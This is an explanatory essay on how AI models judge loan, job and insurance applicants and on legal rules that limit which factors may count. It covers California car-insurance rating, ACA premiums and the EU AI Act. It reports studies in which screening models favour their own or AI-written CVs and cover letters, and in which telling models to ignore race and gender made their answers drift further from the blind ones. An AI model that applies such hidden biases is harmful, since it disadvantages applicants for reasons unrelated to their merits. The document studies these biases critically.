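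This process explains how a model can come to write in a certain style, but it doesn't establish that the model will favour that style when it judges other people's applications. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models that share the same base model but were then trained differently. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct learned from example answers, and QwQ-32B learned from rewards for answers that a computer could check. In the loan task, the search found a 2.3-point preference for formal tone in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and none in QwQ-32B. Later training may therefore affect which factors count, although the search can easily miss an effect of that size. Also, neither training method depends on a reward model of the kind described above.

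### Applications written by AI

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs and cover letters. If the models that screen these applications favour a style common in AI writing, those applicants gain an advantage unrelated to their qualifications.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports a small test of two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. The campaign group reused its old job adverts and applied with both human-written and ChatGPT-generated CVs. The ChatGPT versions scored higher on both platforms, even though one had a bracketed placeholder in place of the applicant's degree. The CVs were not counterfactual pairs, because ChatGPT had worked from the job advert and repeated its language. The group suggests that keyword matching may explain the difference in scores.

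In the same test, identical CVs could receive different scores. One human-written CV got between 5.5 and 7.23 out of ten on Talenteria when the group submitted it for ten identical legal jobs. With a pass mark of 6, the applicant could have passed or failed with no change to the CV or the job. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since updated its models and scoring, so the results may not reflect its current product.

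Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in wide use, removed the opening summary from each, and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The model acting as recruiter then received the human summary and its own, in random order, and chose the stronger. The instructions kept the AI summaries within the usual length of the human ones, so an AI summary could not be chosen just for being longer.

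After accounting for differences in quality, the researchers found that the major models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than human ones. An 82-point gap means that a model choosing between two equally good summaries picks its own 91 times out of 100. The researchers controlled for quality with statistical measures of the writing, and separately with the judgements of 18 human raters. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting.

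Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to models' ability to recognise their own writing. They told the models to ignore where a résumé came from, and separately combined each model's vote with those of smaller models that recognise their own writing less well. These measures reduced the models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%, leaving much of it in place. Self-recognition also doesn't explain some of the results well. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own summaries over human ones but did not consistently favour them over those of other models. One would expect this if it were responding to features that AI writing has in common.

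The models in that experiment, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (November 2026) used a wider range. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs with fifty candidates each, and nine models screened them. Some models' letters did consistently better than others', regardless of the candidates' qualifications. Letters from models that run on a user's own equipment did worse, and the screening models also favoured their own letters. The study traces both patterns to particular features of style, which the screening models often unanimously rewarded or penalised.

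A cover letter that ChatGPT wrote is poor evidence of how well the applicant writes, even if good writing is a proper consideration for many jobs. If the screening models agree on which features to penalise, an applicant who chose the wrong writing program could face the same disadvantage at one employer after another. No list of protected attributes includes the program someone used to write a cover letter, and a search for factors that might influence a biased human would probably miss it too.

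## Why not simply lengthen the list of forbidden attributes?

A legislature that objects to criteria such as phone type, formal tone or choice of writing program could add them to the list of forbidden attributes, which already includes race, sex and religion. Courts and employers know how such lists work, so this would be a smaller change than specifying every consideration an AI decision-maker may rely on.

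### Protected and relevant

Whether the law protects a characteristic is a separate matter from whether it is relevant to a decision. A factor can therefore fall into any of four cells:

| | Relevant to the decision | Irrelevant to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Age, in setting a drug dose | Religion, in a loan |
| Not protected | Repayment history, in a loan | Type of phone, in a loan |

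The table lists phone type as irrelevant because relevance here depends on what the decision is for, not on whether the factor predicts the outcome.

A forbidden-attribute rule and a permitted-factor rule give different results for the drug dose as well as the phone. If age is on the forbidden list, a dosing program must recommend the same dose for a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old whose files are otherwise identical, although older people often clear drugs from the body more slowly. A sensible list of permitted factors for dosing would include age. The forbidden list is therefore stricter for the dose, though it is more lenient for the phone. When a protected attribute is among the permitted factors, neither rule prohibits everything the other prohibits.

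Discrimination statutes can deal with the drug dose by making an exception. In other cases they deliberately exclude a relevant factor. British law, as Sargeant and Magnusson explain, forbids treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic even if there is a true difference in risk or ability. Insurers could use sex to assess risk on the basis of actuarial data until the European Court of Justice ended the practice in 2012. A rule that excluded only irrelevant factors would have let them continue. Such a rule also failed to protect Ethel Short, the married teacher in Poole, because her judges thought marriage was relevant. The protected list is therefore worth keeping whatever else the law adds, but how to deal with the phone remains an open question.

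### What a longer list would need

The list would need many additions. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) mentions Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with certain numbers and letters (such as 4A), lenders that looked at how fast a borrower scrolled through a website, and job applicants who did better if they applied through the Chrome browser. Banning one factor may just lead the model to rely on another, as happened with the knee X-rays. A lender's model that has no data on the make of a borrower's phone may still have data on the browser, which often indicates the make.

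Checking compliance also gets harder as the list grows. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system can treat men and women equally, and black and white people equally, and still treat black women much worse than white men. To rule this out, an auditor has to compare every combination of attributes. Nine yes-or-no attributes make 512 combinations, and twenty make more than a million. A lender with 100,000 customers would average about 195 people in each of the 512 groups, but most of the million groups would be empty.

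The auditor also needs to know who belongs to each group. To find out whether a model disadvantages dog owners, the lender would have to ask its customers whether they own a dog, which it otherwise has no reason to ask. Regoli and colleagues leave open whether developers should collect sensitive data solely to test for bias. Many people would also refuse to provide it. If the law only requires the lender to delete the forbidden input, the lender doesn't need to collect this data, but the ban doesn't stop the model from using proxies.

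Legislatures do sometimes lengthen the list successfully. An American statute bars employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information, and Quebec prohibits discrimination based on "social condition". Both are broad categories that a legislator could describe in advance, which nobody could have done for an attribute as specific as "flat 4A".

### Groups without a history

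Wachter's article is the most thorough attempt to bring such factors within discrimination law. She writes about "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others have no human description, such as people whose mouse movements or photographs share a pattern only a program can detect. She leaves aside groups that correlate with race, sex or another protected ground, since existing law can already treat those as proxies.

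European judges are unlikely to add new grounds. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the European Court of Justice refused to recognise obesity as a separate ground, so an obese worker is protected only if the condition counts as a disability. In *Parris* (2016), a pension scheme would pay a surviving partner only if the couple had formed their civil partnership before the member turned 60. David Parris could not meet this condition because civil partnerships were not yet legal when he was that age. He claimed discrimination based on age and sexual orientation together, but the court refused to create a new category combining the two. Wachter thinks a court this cautious is unlikely to recognise dog owners as a protected group.

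She then asks whether the reasons for protecting the existing groups also cover the new ones, and mostly finds that they do not. One reason is that people cannot change their race and should not have to change their religion, whereas owning a dog is a choice and hardly a fundamental one. Another is a history of oppression, which dog owners don't have. Algorithmic groups can also be short-lived, and membership does not follow a person from school to work to the doctor as sex or disability does. Many scholars require a protected group to matter in social life, but people with similar mouse movements don't know that they are a group.

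Wachter also considers whether protected traits deserve protection because they are irrelevant to most decisions. That principle would cover the phone as well. She rejects it, partly because the law forbids some distinctions that are relevant to the employer, such as refusing to hire a woman who might become pregnant. Many scholars also deny that private employers owe anyone a decision on merit. Her main objection is that "AI can make everything relevant". If people who liked green turned out to be better borrowers, a lender could call that preference relevant, and the test would exclude nothing.

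That objection is sound if relevance means correlation, but much weaker if relevance depends on a statute's purpose, as it did in the Australian uranium case. No amount of data would have made the minister's favourite colour a proper ground for granting land. The objection is still strong for a private lender, which doesn't make its decisions under such a statute.

Wachter's two remaining routes are more abstract. On most accounts, discrimination is wrong because it treats someone as inferior, or at least with disrespect. But a lender whose model marks down dog owners need not think less of them, and may not know that the model does it. Accounts of what discrimination law is for usually involve closing a gap between a disadvantaged group and a better-treated one, but an algorithmic group may be such a random mix of people that there is no obvious group to compare it with. Still, Wachter finds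 that these accounts share a concern for people's freedom to pursue their own goals, with access to goods such as education, work and credit. Someone denied a loan because of her mouse movements has lost some of that freedom, whatever the lender thinks of her.

### Criteria that people cannot control

Wachter builds her theory on this common ground. She argues that people can plan their lives only if the criteria for important decisions are stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable. Empirically coherent criteria have a proven, or at least an intuitive, connection with the decision.

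AI systems, in her view, make these conditions almost impossible to meet. They sort people by characteristics that are not fixed at birth but that people in practice cannot control, which she calls "artificial immutability". It has five sources, and the applicant with the Android phone shows how they work:

- Opacity: people don't know what the system uses. The applicant had no idea that the website had logged her phone.
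- Vagueness: people are told too little to act on. The lender might tell her that "device data" counted, without saying which devices do well.
- Instability: the criteria keep changing. If the lender retrains its model next year, a different make of phone may count against her.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the system measures things people do without meaning to, or collects data without their noticing. She chose the phone, but she did not choose to submit it.
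- Lack of a social concept: no ordinary idea corresponds to the group. This one does not apply, since everyone knows what an Android user is.

The phone has several of these features, but the lender could remove most of them by publishing its rule. It could announce on its website that Android users need a higher income than iPhone users to get a loan, and that this will stay the same for five years. The criterion would then be transparent and stable. It would also have a proven statistical connection with default if the lender's customers resembled those of the German furniture shop, though Wachter would want evidence of a causal link. Applicants could even borrow a friend's iPhone before applying. Most people would probably still object to the rule, and of the four qualities, ethical acceptability best explains why.

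Lack of control is also a poor guide to which criteria are acceptable. People have little control over a redundancy that halves their income, yet a lender has good reason to consider their income. Wachter allows for this. She accepts high intelligence as a criterion for university admission, and says her theory leaves open whether using an immutable characteristic is justified in a particular case. The theory identifies criteria that need a justification, but someone still has to decide what counts as one.

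Wachter's proposed remedy builds on the "right to reasonable inferences" that she and Brent Mittelstadt had argued for earlier. Before using a system of this kind, the decision-maker would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for drawing inferences, why those inferences are relevant and acceptable for the particular decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. The lender would have to justify each factor before using it, so an unlisted factor would no longer be allowed by default, as it still would be if dog owners were simply added to a list. This makes her proposal, which was meant to extend discrimination law, close to a permitted-factor rule.

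### The same rule at every lender

Some scholars doubt that an arbitrary criterion is wrong in itself. Wachter cites the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman, who argue this in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. One of their examples is a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces.

Creel and Hellman consider what a rejected applicant might mean by calling this arbitrary. She can't mean that the manager followed no rule, because choosing by shoelace colour is a rule, and an algorithm follows rules too. If she means that the decision failed to serve the public, she has to explain why a private employer owes the public that. They conclude that she is complaining that the manager is bad at finding good workers, which may be true, but the manager has no duty to her to be good at it. Things are different if the employer advertised certain criteria and she relied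 on them, or if it rejected her because of her race, which is wrong whether or not it is efficient. They limit the argument to decisions for which nothing else sets criteria, so it does not excuse an official who ignores a statute.

Creel and Hellman's view changes once many employers use the same program. By 2021 more than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same provider, HireVue, to screen candidates. Rival programs trained on the same data may also reject the same people. An applicant rejected by one eccentric manager can apply elsewhere, but this won't help her if every employer has bought the same eccentric rule. Creel and Hellman argue that being shut out of so much of working life is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, while an accurate one has some, though perhaps not enough.

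One proposal is to choose at random among models that are about equally good. Suppose there are ten such models and ten qualified applicants, and each model wrongly rejects a different applicant. If 20 employers all use the same model, one applicant gets 20 rejections. If each employer picks a model at random, every applicant has a 90% chance of an interview with each employer, or about 18 interviews on average.

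On this account, the woman with the Android phone has a complaint if every lender uses phone type, but not if only one does. Phone type predicted default in the German data, so a lender that uses it may be serving its own interests well, and the criterion is not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. The woman can put up with one odd lender far more easily than with a whole market that uses the same model, a difference that this account captures and Wachter's theory largely leaves out.

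But random selection would not help her much. It works where good models make different mistakes, and if the phone predicts default, most accurate models will probably use it. The scale of the exclusion also doesn't distinguish the phone from a missed payment. Lenders share payment records through credit bureaus, so someone who has repeatedly failed to repay may be unable to borrow anywhere. Many people would accept that, but not the same exclusion for owning the wrong phone. Creel and Hellman can say that lenders have a better justification for excluding someone who hasn't repaid, but it is better because failing to repay has something to do with borrowing.

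### The case for a short list

Someone can think that phone type is a bad criterion and still want to keep it out of discrimination law. The groups on the list face a kind of disadvantage that Android users do not. Tarunabh Khaitan, a legal scholar whom Wachter quotes, describes it as "pervasive, abiding, and substantial", and it usually affects several parts of life at once. Discrimination statutes exist partly to acknowledge that history. Adding phone brands would suggest that losing a loan because of a phone is the same kind of injury as losing it because of race.

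A short list is also easier to apply. The UK's Equality Act names nine characteristics, which a manager can learn in a few minutes. If the law instead allowed a claim over any irrelevant factor, almost everyone refused a job could bring one. Chief Justice Roberts feared this flood of litigation in Engquist's case.

A short list also covers more than it appears to, because it can rule out neutral criteria that disadvantage a protected group. Under the British rules on indirect discrimination, which Sargeant and Magnusson set out, an applicant could challenge the use of phone type if it put, say, women or members of one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. She would not have to prove why it had that effect, although the lender could try to justify the practice. Since 2024, a person outside the disadvantaged group who suffers the same disadvantage can also claim, so a man might win a case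 over phone type because of its effect on women.

This helps only if the burden falls more heavily on a protected group. If Android users were spread evenly across the sexes, religions and ethnic groups, nobody would have a claim. Courts can also be strict about the link between a criterion and a protected attribute. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the European Court of Justice refused to treat an applicant's country of birth as a proxy for his ethnicity, according to European Futures' *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*. American lenders no longer face an effects test under the federal credit regulation.

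The last argument for a short list is that it leaves people free to choose on any other basis. Wachter quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that nobody owes other people a general duty to be rational. A café owner may prefer to hire people who enjoy puns, and a law requiring her to justify that preference would intrude a good deal on her life for little benefit.

The arguments from history and effects support leaving the protected list as it is, but they don't count against a separate rule on what may be considered in, for example, consumer lending. The worry about enforcement is also weaker for such a rule, because a list of permitted factors for one type of decision can be as short and clear as the Equality Act's list of nine characteristics. But the argument from freedom applies to any rule that limits private decisions to relevant factors.

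### Do private firms owe anyone a relevant reason?

The relevant-considerations doctrine binds public officials, who are not supposed to use their powers to satisfy their own wishes. A bank, by contrast, lends money it stands to lose, and it can generally choose its customers as it likes, within the limits of discrimination law and financial regulation.

The applicant may find the difference hard to see, since she may need the loan as badly as someone else needs a public benefit, and similar software may make both decisions. But a decision's importance to the person affected can't be enough to create a duty. A refusal of marriage can matter far more than a refusal of credit, and nobody has to give a relevant reason for it. A stronger argument for a duty is that a large lender offers standard terms to the public and runs one formula on everyone. Requiring it to use relevant factors would restrict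 that formula, which is a much smaller intrusion than restricting the café owner's choice of company at work. The case for a duty is stronger still if most lenders use similar formulas, because the applicant can't escape by going elsewhere.

The European Union has already imposed something like this duty on private firms. Its AI Act bans "social scoring", in which an AI system evaluates people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. The ban applies if that treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state that the ban covers private companies and can reach unfair treatment of people outside the protected groups. Their examples include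 a private credit agency that decides on housing loans using "unrelated personal characteristics" and a life insurer that sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. If an authority investigates, the firm has to show that it used only data related to the context of the score.

These guidelines are not legally binding, as a Commission official told reporters (BusinessWorld, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*). The ban has applied since February 2025, but *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that no authority had yet announced any action to enforce it.

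Even if authorities enforced the ban strictly, it might not help the applicant with the Android phone. The Commission counts a person's type of car as a personal characteristic, so her type of phone is probably one too. But the lender logged the phone during her loan application, so it could argue that the data came from the lending context. The ban is also not aimed at one-off ratings based on data from a single context. She could still argue that refusing her was unjustified, but the lender would reply that predicting default is a legitimate aim and that knowing her type of phone helps it do so.

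According to the Commission, scoring for a legitimate purpose is generally lawful if it complies with legislation that specifies which data are relevant and ensures that the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate. A legislature could settle the argument about the phone by listing the factors lenders may use for consumer loans, as some statutes already do for other decisions.

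## Where does the law already list the only factors that may count?

Two American laws list the only factors insurers may use to set certain prices. California voters passed one for car insurance in 1988, and Congress passed the other for many health insurance premiums in 2010. Both laws are old enough that we can see who pays more when insurers lose a useful factor, and where insurers look for a replacement.

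### Car insurance in California

Under the California law, Proposition 103, an elected insurance commissioner must approve car insurance prices before insurers can charge them. According to the text on FindLaw, insurers must set each premium by the following factors, "in decreasing order of importance":

1. the driver's safety record
2. the number of miles driven each year
3. years of driving experience
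4. other factors that the commissioner adopts by regulation and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss

Using any criterion without approval counts as unfair discrimination, so a driver who objects to an unapproved criterion doesn't have to show that it harms a protected group. An insurer that wanted to charge Android users more would first have to persuade the commissioner to add phone type to the list.

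In administrative law terms, the first three factors are mandatory considerations and the rest are optional. The California Senate Committee on Insurance's *Drive My Car Act* (2026) lists the 15 optional factors now in the regulations. They include the type of car, marital status, academic standing, whether the driver smokes, and the relative frequency and severity of claims by area. The California Code of Regulations' *Use of Rating Factors* also bars any factor based on race, religion, age and several other attributes, although insurers must still consider years of driving experience, which tend to rise with age.

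In 2026 State Senator Cabaldon proposed to stop insurers from charging people more for not using a car's self-driving system. He saw a significant gap in the law because no statute forbade the practice. The state's Department of Insurance replied that insurers already could not do this, because the factor was not on the list of those they may use.

### Limits on weight

California also controls how much each factor counts. The California Code of Regulations' *Factor Weights* defines the weight of a factor as

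weight = B × Σ E_i × |R_i − R̄|

B is the base price and E_i is the share of insured cars in category i. The insurer multiplies the price for that category by R_i, and R̄ is the average multiplier. The safety record must have the largest weight, followed by mileage, then experience, then each optional factor.

Suppose the base price is $1,000 and an insurer multiplies it by 1.3 in cities and 0.7 in rural areas, with half its customers in each. The weight of location is then 1,000 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3), or $300. If the weight of experience is just over $100, location counts for too much. One remedy is to move both multipliers two-thirds of the way to the average of 1, which makes them 1.1 and 0.9 and reduces the weight of location to $100.

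A city driver now pays $1,100 instead of $1,300, and a rural driver pays $900 instead of $700. The insurer collects the same total, so rural drivers are paying for the city drivers' reduction. This is a cross-subsidy, in which one group pays more than its expected claims justify so that another can pay less. The insurer could instead leave the weight of location unchanged and increase the weight of experience, but new drivers would then pay more.

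Because the regulation compares each optional factor separately with experience, several optional factors can still outweigh experience together.

### Who paid for the change

For years, the ranking did little to limit insurers' use of location. In 1998 an administrative law judge ruled that prices relying on ZIP codes were consistent with Proposition 103 (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Upholds Auto Insurance Pricing Based on ZIP Codes*). When Commissioner John Garamendi introduced stricter rules in 2006, he said that insurers had until then been able to set rates mainly by ZIP code or other optional factors (Insurance Journal, 2006).

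Before the change, an insurance industry representative told Insurance Journal (2003) that without location-based pricing, good drivers in rural Mariposa County might pay up to 29.5% more, and the rural poor would subsidise rich neighbourhoods such as Beverly Hills. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the department's studies, which found that most increases would fall on people with worse records, less experience or higher mileage. After the change, the Auto Club of Southern California announced that premiums would fall by an average of $134 for 88% of its customers, a figure Consumer Watchdog also publicised.

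These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Shrinking the location multipliers moves costs to rural drivers, while giving more weight to mileage and driving record moves them to riskier drivers everywhere. The industry's figure also assumed that location-based pricing would disappear, which it did not. The Auto Club's figure covers only one insurer and does not show what the other 12% of its customers paid.

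### Pickups in place of gender

Gender was an optional factor until January 2019, when California's insurance commissioner removed it to bring the list of permitted factors in line with the spirit of the state's civil rights act (California Department of Insurance, 2019). Economist Ozge Demirci examined the results in a preliminary draft, using a national spending survey and the pricing formulas that insurers must file with state regulators.

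Before the ban, men under 25 paid roughly 14% more than women of the same age. Demirci (2022), in *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination*, estimated that the gap then narrowed by 6 percentage points compared with the gap among older Californians, and by 4 points compared with the gap among young drivers in other states. Young men's premiums fell and young women's rose. This too was a cross-subsidy, from young women to young men, who have more accidents.

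The filings also suggest that insurers found a partial substitute for gender. Before the ban, they rated car models popular with young men about 7% riskier than models that appealed equally to everyone, and after the ban the difference grew to about 14%. Premiums for pickup owners rose by around 9% relative to other drivers. A careful young woman with a pickup could therefore pay more both because insurers could no longer charge her less than a young man and because she drove a vehicle popular with young men.

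The evidence is only suggestive. The 4-point estimate shrinks to about 1 point, which could be due to chance, when the calculation omits details such as the driver's age and car. The pickup estimate compares prices before and after the ban without a comparison state, so a rise in repair costs for pickups might explain some of it. The effect on older women is also unclear. Demirci found little difference between men's and women's premiums after 25, but Pew Charitable Trusts' *What?* (2019) reported research in which women often paid more than men as they got older, sometimes by hundreds of dollars.

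Similarly, the gap between men's and women's car premiums in Europe grew fourfold after the EU stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums in 2012, according to United Policyholders' *Gender can no longer be used to calculate auto insurance rates*. An analyst suggested that this was because men tend to drive larger, more expensive cars and some mostly male occupations have worse claims records.

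The single factor "type of car" covers hundreds of models, and a pricing formula can use differences between them to recover much of the information the regulator removed. California requires the make and model to have a substantial relationship to losses, but models popular with young men may well meet that requirement, partly because of who drives them.

### Occupation and group discounts

Neither occupation nor education is on California's list. But another section of Proposition 103 lets insurers sell group plans "without restriction as to the purpose of the group, occupation or type of group". Insurers have used it to offer discounts to teachers, nurses and people in many other occupations. By 2019 a quarter of Californians were getting group discounts of 1.5% to 25.9%, and drivers in poorer areas were less likely to get them (InsuranceNewsNet's *Calif. Insurance Commissioner Sees ‘Disturbing’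 Trends In Auto Insurance Discounts*).

The department drafted a rule that would have made group membership an optional factor, subject to the limits on weight. The California Assembly Insurance Committee's *The Uncertain Future of Auto and Home Group Insurance* (2020) objected that the voters had written a separate test for group plans, under which rates are fair if the insurer averages them broadly across the group. It also pointed out that one insurer's discount for secretaries reached many low-paid workers. Group membership was still not among the 15 factors the Senate committee listed in April 2026. The list therefore limits the price within a group, but not which occupations an insurer can choose to give a group price.

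### Driving data

In other states, insurers can offer telematics, in which a device or phone app records how someone drives. California allows only one source for the safety record, the state's file of traffic convictions and at-fault crashes. The California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would have let drivers choose telematics instead. Because a state court had ruled in 2005 that only the commissioner may add optional factors, the bill's supporters presented telematics as a new way to measure the safety record, the first mandatory factor, which Proposition 103 never defined.

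The bill's supporters had a good argument about fairness. The bill cited a 2022 study that found that, among neighbourhoods with similar levels of speeding, police stopped more drivers where more non-White people lived. Speeding measured by telematics was unrelated to a neighbourhood's racial make-up. The official driving record is a permitted factor, but it partly reflects where police patrol.

Opponents worried about what a telematics score would contain. The Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* complained that the bill required neither tests for unfair discrimination nor transparency about the algorithms. Consumer Watchdog's director said in Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* that Proposition 103 makes everything that goes into a rate public, whereas telematics scores are private by nature. The list of permitted factors would name one factor, the safety record,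 but a company's model would determine how braking, speed and phone use combine to produce it. Putting "credit score" on a list of permitted factors for loans creates the same problem.

Experience elsewhere doesn't settle whether drivers would gain. In Maryland in 2023, telematics lowered the premium for 31.2% of enrolled drivers, raised it for 23.6% and left it unchanged for the rest (Darmiento (2026), in *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies*). The bill died in August 2026, after the department estimated that it would need 14 more staff to administer it. During her campaign for commissioner, Jane Kim told Capitol Weekly that she was sceptical. She claimed victory in November's election (Jergler (2026), in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*).

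### Health insurance premiums

The 2010 Affordable Care Act has a shorter list, which applies to people who buy their own health insurance or get it through a small employer. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42, §300gg*, the premium for a given plan may vary only by family size, area, age and tobacco use. The oldest adults may pay at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most 1.5 times as much as other people. These limits have applied since January 2014, and states may set stricter ones, as CMS's *Market Rating Reforms* explains.

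The insurer works out a price for each member of a family and adds them up:

premium = Σ (base price × area × age × tobacco)

A health insurer may charge a family for no more than three children under 21, according to Health Net's *Rating variation limits*. For example, a family might have two 40-year-old parents, one of whom smokes, and four children under 15. If the plan's base price for a 21-year-old is $400 a month and the multiplier for the family's area is 1.1, the area-adjusted price is $440. The standard federal age multipliers are 1.278 at 40 and 0.765 for a young child.

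| Family member | Calculation | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| Parent who doesn't smoke | 440 × 1.278 | $562.32 |
| Parent who smokes | 440 × 1.278 × 1.5 | $843.48 |
| Three of the four children | 3 × 440 × 0.765 | $1,009.80 |
| Total, before any subsidy | | $2,415.60 |

If the parent who doesn't smoke has diabetes, the family still pays $2,415.60. Illness predicts medical costs very well, and Congress left it off the list for that reason, so that sick people could afford insurance.

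Healthy people and young people cover the difference. Suppose a plan has equal numbers of 21-year-olds, who cost $200 a month each, and 64-year-olds, who cost $1,000. To cover its costs within the 3-to-1 limit, the insurer must charge them $300 and $900. If half the young people decide this is a bad deal and leave, the prices must rise to about $314 and $943, which may drive out more of them. The act tries to prevent this spiral by subsidizing many buyers. It also transfers money from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones, so insurers gain less by avoiding sick people.

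Insurers have still found ways to discourage some sick people from enrolling. Douglas Jacobs and Benjamin Sommers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that 12 of the 48 plans they examined made patients pay at least 30% of the cost of every drug in a common class of HIV medicines. A person with HIV had good reason to choose another plan. The premiums complied with the list of permitted factors, but the list covers only premiums, so insurers could discourage these patients through drug charges instead.

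The act is also stricter about new data than California's law is. An insurer may not charge an individual buyer less because her fitness tracker shows that she runs every morning, however well running predicts her medical costs. No commissioner can add exercise to the four factors, so insurers would have to persuade Congress to add it.

### Relevance tests without a list

Other laws require some connection between a factor and a decision but leave the decision-maker to work out which factors qualify. One is the EU's ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act. The ban might not stop a lender from using an applicant's phone type. Since August 2025, firms that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

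The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, includes a principle called purpose limitation: an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under a second principle, data minimisation, the data must be relevant and limited to what those purposes require. In *Mousse* (2025), the European Court of Justice applied these principles to a French rail company that made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The company wanted to address customers politely, but the court held that it didn't need their titles to sell them a ticket.

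A lender would need a more careful defense than that for collecting phone types. It could say that its purpose is to predict default and cite the results from the German furniture shop. The applicant could reply that the lender didn't need her phone type because it could ask about her income. The outcome would depend on how much accuracy the lender can claim to need, which the regulation doesn't specify.

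American employment law tests whether a requirement is job-related, but usually only after someone has shown that it disproportionately excludes a protected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Black applicants were far less likely to meet these requirements, and the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. Congress put the test into statute in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order cannot repeal the statute, and workers can still sue. If a hiring model favours a formal tone without disadvantaging a protected group, nobody can use this test to challenge that preference, even if tone is irrelevant to the job.

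American lenders must give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and this year's changes to the credit regulation kept that duty. Lenders can't simply write that an applicant's score was too low. They must disclose a reason even if the applicant can't see its connection with creditworthiness, and the official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. So a lender whose model refused someone mainly because of her phone would have to write the letter that, as the applicant argued earlier, no public official would dare to send. The letter would tell her what to complain about, but the duty to disclose doesn't make the phone an improper reason.

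### What made the closed lists workable

Car and health insurers each price one kind of contract based on one main outcome, the cost of claims. They do this for millions of people, so a regulator can use past claims to check whether a proposed factor predicts losses and to calculate its weight. Both tasks would be much harder if the purpose were less specific. "Substantial relationship to the risk of loss" is a usable test for a car policy, but "substantial relationship to being a good employee" would mean different things for a nurse and a programmer.

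Advance filing was at least as important in California as the list itself. Insurers have to submit their formulas before using them, so an unapproved factor is visible in the filing, and Demirci could track the change in the ratings of pickups. The commissioner can also amend the list without a new statute, as happened with gender, but changes can be slow. California still measures safety records much as it did in 1989. The federal health list has lasted even though it can't be amended this way, probably because its main aim is to share the cost of illness, and better predictions don't weaken the case for that.

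The people who pay more must also stay in the market. Californians have to insure their cars, and subsidies keep many healthy people in the health plans. Borrowers are freer to leave, but a list that bound every lender would at least prevent other lenders from offering them a better price based on their phone.

Consumer lending meets most of the other conditions. Lenders make the same decision many times, they soon learn who repays, and in the United States a federal agency already writes detailed rules for them. Hiring would be much harder. Employers want different things even from people with the same job title, many hire too few people to test a factor, and no agency approves their criteria in advance.

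## How can a model be confined to permitted factors?

A California car insurer can follow its list of permitted factors by filing a formula that contains nothing else. Suppose a regulator similarly limits consumer lenders to income, existing debt and repayment history. A lender whose language model reads whole applications has no such formula to file, so it needs another way to stop the donation to the mosque, the lower-case typing and the Android phone from affecting the answer. In the notation used earlier, its decision procedure f has to satisfy f(x) = g(r(x)), where r(x) contains only the three permitted facts.

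### Leaving the other facts out

The most direct method is to give the model r(x) and nothing else. If the lender's records are a table, an engineer deletes every column except the three permitted ones. The model then receives the same input for any two applicants with the same figures, so no unlisted factor can lead it to treat them differently, including factors nobody has thought of. The engineer only has to make sure that no other information reaches the model, such as an application number that shows whether the person applied through the iPhone app.

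One way to confine a language model to permitted factors is to leave the file intact and tell the model to ignore everything else. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested how well this works in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 scenarios in which someone needs a yes-or-no decision, such as a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 versions. They also wrote a blind version of each scenario that mentioned neither. They compared how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" on the full and blind versions, measured in logits (the logarithm of the odds).

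For GPT-4.1, the average difference was 3.85 logits, enough to turn an even chance of a "yes" into 98%. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the difference to 4.64, and asking it to answer as if it had never known them increased it to 9.24. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the corresponding differences were 1.34, 2.49 and 5.46. Both models are now old, but the result shows why a lender shouldn't assume that such an instruction works. The instructions did partly reduce the average gaps between groups, so a lender that checked only those gaps might have thought the instructions were helping, even though individual answers had moved further from the blind ones.

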